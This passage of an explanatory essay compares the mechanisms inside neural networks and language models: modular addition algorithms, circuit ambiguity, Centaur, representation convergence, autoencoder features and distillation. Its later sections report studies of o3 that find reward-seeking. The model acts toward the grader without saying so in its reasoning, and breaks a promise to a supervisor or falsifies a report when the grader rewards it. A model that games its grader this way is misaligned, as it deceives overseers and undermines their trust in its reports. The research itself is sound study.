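| 1 + 1 | 30° and 30° | 30° | 60° | 1 | 1 |
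| 8 + 6 | 240° and 180° | 210° | 420°, or 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 330° and 90° | 30° | 60° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 300° and 120° | none | none | 1 | 0 |

The last pair shows the weakness of the pizza method. Two numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre whatever their sum, so the midpoint can't be used to find the sum. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The trained pizza network used several circles, so that numbers nearly opposite on one were closer together on another. It got 33% of the sums right using only one circle and all of them right using six.

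Zhong and colleagues used two tests to distinguish the algorithms, which cannot be told apart from the networks' final answers alone. One measures how much the score for the correct answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. They divided the average spread of scores among pairs with the same difference by the spread among all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the score, as expected for the pizza algorithm. The result was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

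The other test compares the effect on the score of slightly changing the first number's internal representation with the effect of slightly changing the second's. The pizza algorithm uses only the average, so the same change to either number has the same effect. The clock algorithm multiplies the numbers' coordinates, so the effect of changing one number depends on the other. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

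The test based on scores uses only the network's outputs, but these contain more detail than its final answers. As in Pagan and colleagues' study of rats, the test worked because researchers already had specific mechanisms in mind that would produce different results.

A small change in design determined which algorithm a network learned. Transformers have an attention mechanism, which can multiply signals together. Zhong and colleagues varied its strength from zero, where attention is the same for every input, to its normal level. Networks with weak attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with strong attention learned the clock algorithm, though some may have used a mixture. Only 34% of the networks with one layer met the team's strict criterion for circular representations, so many of the others probably used a different method.

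Whether the clock and the pizza count as different mechanisms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders after division by several suitable smaller numbers. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. In one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, a group of units responded to numbers about four apart. A group like this narrows down the answer, and several groups together identify it. The clock and pizza networks could share this strategy even though one multiplies and the other averages.

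### Two networks that draw the same skull

The addition networks could still differ in the scores that determined their answers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks whose entire output matched. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces a picture that shows its behaviour for every input in its domain.

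One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the parents of each generation, and a program randomly changed the networks that drew them. One line of pictures led to a skull, though nobody had set a target. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent layered form, gave a copy random weights, and trained it by gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error) to produce the same picture, and the two skulls look identical.

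A unit's activity across all pixels can also be plotted as a picture, so the team could see how each network built up the skull. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and some units corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. The trained network's internal pictures were a disorderly patchwork and became symmetric only in the final layer, so the network seems to have drawn the two halves of the skull separately.

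Kumar and colleagues also changed the weights one at a time. In the bred network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, and most changes left a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changes distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Changing the weights therefore revealed a difference between the networks that could not be seen in their original images, which matched at every pixel.

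The trained network still looked disorderly when the team examined other combinations of units instead of single ones, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. The bred network still produced meaningful variations. The team ran these tests because the trained network might have seemed equally orderly if they looked at the right combinations of units.

The comparison does not show which part of the breeding process made the difference. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the process with AI models instead of people choosing the pictures. One of the resulting skulls changed fairly smoothly when researchers altered its network's weights, but the network lacked neat controls for features such as the mouth. Both the skulls and the search method differed from those in the gradient descent experiment. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity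 Regime* (2026) found that gradient descent can also produce well-organised networks, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

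The transformer predicted planets' paths accurately, even in simulated solar systems it had not seen. The team then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. If it already used forces to predict orbits, it should have learned this easily, but its force predictions were poor. When the team searched for a formula that fitted these predictions, they got a different nonsensical law of gravity for each set of solar systems they used.

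Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They adapt a network to many small, made-up tasks in which the answer depends only on the true state of the world, then test it on new inputs. A network that relies on the true state should give the same answer for inputs that lead to the same state, and often different answers for inputs that lead to different states. Networks trained on the board game Othello tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A network can predict a legal next move from the set of legal moves alone, without representing the position of every piece.

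The probe measures what a network learns easily, so it is only indirect evidence about how the network makes its original predictions. The transformer might represent the force in a form that further training does not readily use. But a network that used Newton's law to predict orbits would probably have done better than this one did.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified reasons for the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated random representation, so the transformer had to learn from data which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, which made distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

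The amount of history available to the transformer then determined which method it learned. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force. Newton's law needs only the last two positions, because over a short time step Δ*t*, with the sun at the origin,

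next position ≈ 2**r** − **r**′ − (*GM***r**/|**r**|³)(Δ*t*)²

Here **r** is the current position, **r**′ is the previous one, *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Both methods can predict an orbit, so accurate predictions alone would not have shown which one the transformer used.

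### Many explanations of one network

Besides the problem that different networks can do the same task in different ways, a single network can have several explanations, even when researchers know all its weights. To explain a network, researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce a behaviour, and then describe what each part of the circuit does.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether searching a network for the circuit that explains its behaviour leads to a unique answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had an average of about 536 valid interpretations.

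So many interpretations are possible because units have graded activity, while the explanations use true and false. Suppose a unit's activity is 0 when neither input is true, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if a researcher counts any activity above 0.5 as "true", and AND if the threshold is 1.5. XOR can also be written as several formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

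Starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not solve the problem. The team tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network's activity, including perfect matches for both. Each match passed a causal test, in which changing a step of the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activity in the network. So even perturbations may not single out an explanation if researchers can freely choose how to interpret the activity.

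Increasing the number of units in each hidden layer from two to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, which fits the idea that more demanding tasks leave fewer possibilities. Considering only the simplest circuits still left more than one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is only to predict or control the network. It matters more if someone claims to have found the algorithm the network uses. The network still has only one set of weights, and the ambiguity is in how to simplify them.

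### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits with different connections may still describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model read a list of words that ended by repeating its first five words, and had to produce the word that had followed them the first time. The team drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, and from a mixture of bands. They removed connections that made little difference to the output and kept the rest as a circuit. They repeated this with new words to obtain 75 circuits.

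The circuits looked very different. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. But two circuits from the same band shared only 38%, so most of the variation had little to do with how rare the words were.

To check whether the differences mattered, the team took the connections that all the conditions shared and added those found with only one band of words. The added connections improved the model's accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team also swapped internal activity between runs with rare and common words, and found no reliable evidence that the model processed the two kinds of words differently.

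The individual circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues say this is because the rare-word circuits are slightly larger and include more of the connections that the others need.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these networks, switching off components confirmed that the two tasks relied on different parts, and the tests correctly found different circuits with different functions. The main tests did not look for differences between word positions or within a component, so the model could still treat rare and common words differently at a finer level.

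In other cases, one task does involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) warns that averaging over many examples can merge these mechanisms into a single circuit. The study sorted examples into groups before looking for circuits in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. On one task, a circuit found with three-operand problems also worked on two-operand problems, but a circuit found with two-operand problems did not work on three-operand ones. On another task, neither of two circuits worked on the other's examples. To tell whether two circuits reflect different mechanisms, researchers therefore need to test each circuit on the other's examples as well as compare their connections.

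## Claims that AI systems think alike

Small trained networks are simple enough for researchers to compare their mechanisms directly. With large language models, people more often rely on indirect evidence, such as a model's choices, patterns in its internal activity, or its own account of how it reached an answer.

### A language model trained on human choices

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They left the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B unchanged and trained additional weights equal to 0.15% of its size. Only the predictions of people's choices counted towards the training score, so this was behaviour cloning of people rather than flies.

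The team tested Centaur on people and experiments that were not in its training data. The score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability Centaur gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
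| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the person's actual choice, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat these models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them.

This breadth is the best argument that Centaur captures something about human cognition. A model that had only memorised its training experiments would not have predicted choices in new ones. Centaur also behaved like people when it continued from its own earlier choices instead of a real person's. In one task, it explored uncertain options about as much as people do.

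However, some of the tests were newer to Centaur than others. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises inferring shared cognitive mechanisms from replicated behaviour, and argues that interpreting such a model requires examining its training data carefully. The test with the new story used magic carpets, but Centaur had trained on the same task with spaceships. Before the test with three options, it had also trained on similar tasks with two options and with more than three. On that test, the specialised model scored 0.98, close to the 1.10 that guessing would give, so Centaur's large lead is partly due to a weak competitor.

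A two-stage task shows why even an excellent fit to behaviour doesn't establish the mechanism behind it. A player's first choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another, where a second choice may bring a reward. When a reward follows one of the rare transitions, people who learn by habit tend to repeat their first choice, while people who plan using the transition probabilities tend to switch. People vary between these strategies, and Centaur's simulated players covered the same range. But Centaur models a population rather than a single person, so it might contain both strategies and switch between them, or it might have learned a third method that predicts what either kind of person would do.

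Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also helped to predict how long people took to make it. A statistical model using this uncertainty accounted for 58% of the variation in response times, compared with 38% for the specialised models. But Centaur does the same amount of computation for easy and hard choices. Its uncertainty indicates which choices people find difficult, but it does not reproduce the process that makes people slower to decide.

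Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with brain scans of 94 people doing the two-stage task. They used regression to predict activity in each brain region from the network's internal activity. Centaur predicted brain activity better than Llama did, even though it was not trained on brain data. This is evidence that learning to predict choices made the network's activity more informative about people's brains. As with the simulated rat, though, regression detects shared information better than shared computation. Any network that kept track of recent choices and rewards would probably predict some brain activity, because brains keep track of them too.

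A useful test would be to change only the instructions. If told to pick the option that pays less, most people would reverse their choices, but a model that had learned to continue the patterns in earlier choices might not.

### Do large models represent the world in the same way?

Researchers can compare two AI models without having to measure a brain. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They tested it on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they used an image model to find the ten most similar pictures, and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten similar pictures.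 The overlap with image models was greater for more capable language models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Wider networks have more dimensions in which chance resemblances can occur. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match among them, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

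To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues randomly re-paired the pictures and captions many times and recomputed the score each time. If τ is a score that random pairings rarely exceed, the corrected score is

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score *s* is below τ. Suppose a large model scores 0.50 and a small one 0.35, but τ is 0.40 for the large model and 0.20 for the small one. The corrected scores are 0.17 and 0.19, so the large model's advantage disappears.

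They applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between language ability and a common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and agreement about nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are similar to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or the exact distances, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

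The agreement about neighbours also depends on how many items are compared. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures and captions. With 1,024 pairs, an image model and a language model shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million, they shared only 0.08. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, an image model's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's is a caption about the same make. Agreement between pairs of image models persisted as the collection grew, so the drop was specific to comparisons between images and text.

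Koepke and colleagues concluded that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. When they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed stable. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore attribute the drop in agreement among the ten nearest items at least partly to a change in what the test measures, because those items are much closer together in a larger collection. They also dispute the finding that overall convergence disappears, which can result from correcting the best score among all layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the upward trend remained after correction. They regard overall convergence as an open question.

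Two models could give every input the same nearest neighbours and still process information differently. Comparing neighbours shows how a layer arranges its inputs, not how the network produced that arrangement or what later layers do with it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related philosophical objection that a correlation between two models does not establish that both represent the same thing. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may require examining how networks use their representations in tasks.

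### Do models contain the same features?

Researchers can compare models in more detail by looking for the same features in each. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's activity into a small number of components and rebuild the activity from them. Each component is a feature and corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity. One feature might become active for percentage signs, for example, and another for words such as "often".

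If these features were the model's own basic concepts, a new autoencoder trained on the same model should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the autoencoder's random starting weights. They counted two features as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Only 42% of features were shared between two runs on a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features were also clearly interpretable.

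Two autoencoders trained on the same language model can learn different features. These differences cannot reflect different ways of thinking, because the model is the same. A comparison of two models therefore first needs a measure of how many features two autoencoders share on one model. If that figure is about 30%, and the two models also share 30% of their features, the comparison has found no difference between the models.

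Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that the average feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. They used a different model and a looser matching rule, so the figure does not contradict Paulo and Belrose's. Removing features that hardly ever recurred damaged the reconstruction less than removing features that almost always recurred, even when four times as many were removed.

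As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activity in every run, but each run divided that region differently. A direction midway between three perpendicular features has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as new even though a combination of the three can reproduce it exactly. The linear systems had a similar ambiguity.

Two autoencoders can reconstruct a model's activity about equally well without learning the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on different amounts of data from the model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well, but only 2% of its features strictly matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder.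 With 50 million tokens, 29% of the features matched.

The best evidence for shared features comes from Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*. They trained a single set of features for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. This set explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activity as separate autoencoders. The features selected independently for each model largely overlapped. The team could also connect a new model without changing the features.

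However, the team trained the system to make the models agree, and each model had its own trained encoder and decoder to translate its activity into the shared features and back. Flexible encoders and decoders can hide differences, as the example of the fly with a worm's wiring showed. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found that a related method, which also trains one set of features on two models, overestimates what they share when their activity differs substantially. *SharedSAE* supports the claim that one set of features can describe all four models, but it does not show that the models use those features in the same computations.

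### Models trained to copy other models

In knowledge distillation, engineers train a smaller "student" network to reproduce a larger "teacher" network's outputs. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible answer, which carry more information than the chosen answer alone. Distillation is therefore a good place to look for evidence that copying behaviour can also copy the mechanism behind it.

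In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with DistilGPT2, a six-layer model trained to imitate it. Both models had to continue a series of numbers scattered through short phrases. Haskins and Adams disabled one component at a time and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct next number over the last number in the series. The most important attention heads, which move information between words, had recognisable roles in both models.

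| Role of the attention head | Fall in teacher | Fall in student |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting repeated items | 28% | no matching head |
| Detecting the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moving number information to the end | 42% | 73% |
| Attending to the last number to find the next | 35% | 78% |

DistilGPT2 kept the outline of its teacher GPT-2's method but relied much more on each part. One of its layers did work that GPT-2 divided between two, and DistilGPT2 lacked a component that pushed GPT-2 towards the wrong answer. Similar performance was also a poor indicator of similar computation. On this task, a student of BERT came closer to its teacher's performance than DistilGPT2 did, but its components matched its teacher's less well.

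The student may have inherited the shared outline from the teacher's layers rather than learned it by copying outputs. The three matched heads have the same numbers within their layers in both models (4, 11 and 1). With 12 heads per layer, this would happen by chance only once in 1,728 cases, which suggests that the student started with some of the teacher's layers. A student that started from random weights would be a better test of whether copying outputs produces the same method.

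### When a model explains itself

A model's explanation of how it solved a problem may not match how it computed the answer. In 2025, Anthropic found that one of its models explained addition by the method taught in school, adding column by column and carrying, although it had computed the answer in another way. One plausible reason is that a model can learn the standard explanation from text without access to its own computation, in which case the explanation is another piece of behaviour to account for.

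Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is better evidence, because the model can use that text to produce the answer. But the text can leave out what drives the answer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined two versions of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, from different points in training. They looked for reasoning about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the versions wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without written reasoning about the grader.

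### Separating two motives for the same behaviour

A model might write good code because it aims to do what users and developers want, or because it aims for whatever the grader rewards. If the grader rewards what people want, both motives lead to the same behaviour, so more tests of that kind cannot distinguish them. Højmark and colleagues call the second motive reward-seeking, and they tested for it by changing what models believed about the grader.

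They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. The team then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

(rate of style A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of style A when users prefer A)

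A model that follows the grader might use style A in 90% of cases in the first condition and 10% in the second, a difference of +80 percentage points. The difference would be −80 for a model that follows users and 0 for one that ignores both.

The documents need to describe opposing preferences because, in early experiments that described only one party's preference, models sometimes inferred that others shared it. A model could then have adopted the grader's style to please users. The team also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because some models recognised prompts that included them as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

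To check the method, the team trained versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted, though less than the original model did. The method may be more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for establishing what any one version ultimately follows.

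The team then tested o3 at four points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, it increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

Another experiment tested a choice with more serious consequences than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking that promise.

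| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader valued finishing the task | Broke promise when grader valued honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, OpenAI's leadership held the opposite preference. The late version was more honest than the early one in one condition and much less honest in the other. Its honesty therefore depended far more than the early version's on what it believed the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

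These results come from a single training run, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The test also does not show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, or which parts of the network are responsible. But it identifies something the behaviour depends on, which researchers could not have learned by watching the original model. Changing a model's belief plays the same role here as silencing a neuron in a fly.

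### What a claim of shared cognition should state

A claim that two language models add numbers in the same way first needs to specify the level of description. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) apply Marr's three levels to the question of which properties of brains would make AI safer, and doubt that any one level will be enough. For addition, "the same way" could mean the same answers, the same steps or corresponding components. The clock and pizza networks would count as alike at some of these levels and different at others.

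The claim also needs testing on a range of inputs. All 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers can be tested, but a model might use another method for longer numbers or word problems. Errors are likely to reveal more about the method than correct answers do, as with people who count up or recall sums from memory.

A similarity score means little without a low and a high baseline. The low baseline should come from networks that do not share the mechanism, including ones with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders trained on random networks still produced plausible-looking features. The high baseline should come from measuring one model twice, as the autoencoder reruns do. If the comparison uses a trained translator, researchers should train the one for the control networks just as much, for the same reason that a shuffled connectome needs fair tuning.

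Matched interventions provide the strongest evidence. If both models calculate the last digit separately from the rough size of the sum, disabling the part that calculates the last digit in each should produce answers that are about right but end in the wrong digit. Researchers should choose the corresponding parts before seeing the effects, because if they tried enough pairs, they could find one whose removal has similar effects. Knockout training built this kind of match between a network and a fly's neurons into the training process.

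Finally, the result should hold for several training runs of each model. Models from separate runs can learn different mechanisms, as the 50 flyvis models did, so a match between one run of each language model could be an accident of their starting weights. If only some runs match, the claim should include how many.

### Where the comparison with flies breaks down

An AI model's weights fully specify the network's connections, whereas a connectome leaves some of their properties unmeasured. Developers can alter any part of the model, undo the change and run it again on exactly the same input, and the model has no time to compensate as a fly might. Researchers who have the weights therefore have less reason to rely on behaviour alone when they claim that two models share a mechanism. But even with complete access, more than one explanation can fit, as happened with the tiny networks that computed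 XOR.

Flies are in one respect easier to compare than language models, because biologists can recognise thousands of the same cell types in different flies and silence the same type in each. Two separately trained language models have no parts already identified as equivalent, so researchers must first work out which parts correspond. The method they use to match them can create some of the similarity they find.

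Repeating the training is also cheap for a small network but extremely expensive for a leading language model, so researchers may have only one run to study. Many language models are trained on much of the same text, or on each other's outputs. Like the monkeys' shared ancestry, this makes a common mechanism more plausible, but it also makes agreement between two models weaker evidence that every capable system would arrive at the same solution.

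Comparisons with people are also limited because experimenters can fully inspect only the AI model. They cannot switch off chosen neurons in a volunteer's brain to match a change in Centaur. But they can give people and models the same altered instructions, or the same new information about how their choices will be scored, and check whether both change their behaviour in the same way.
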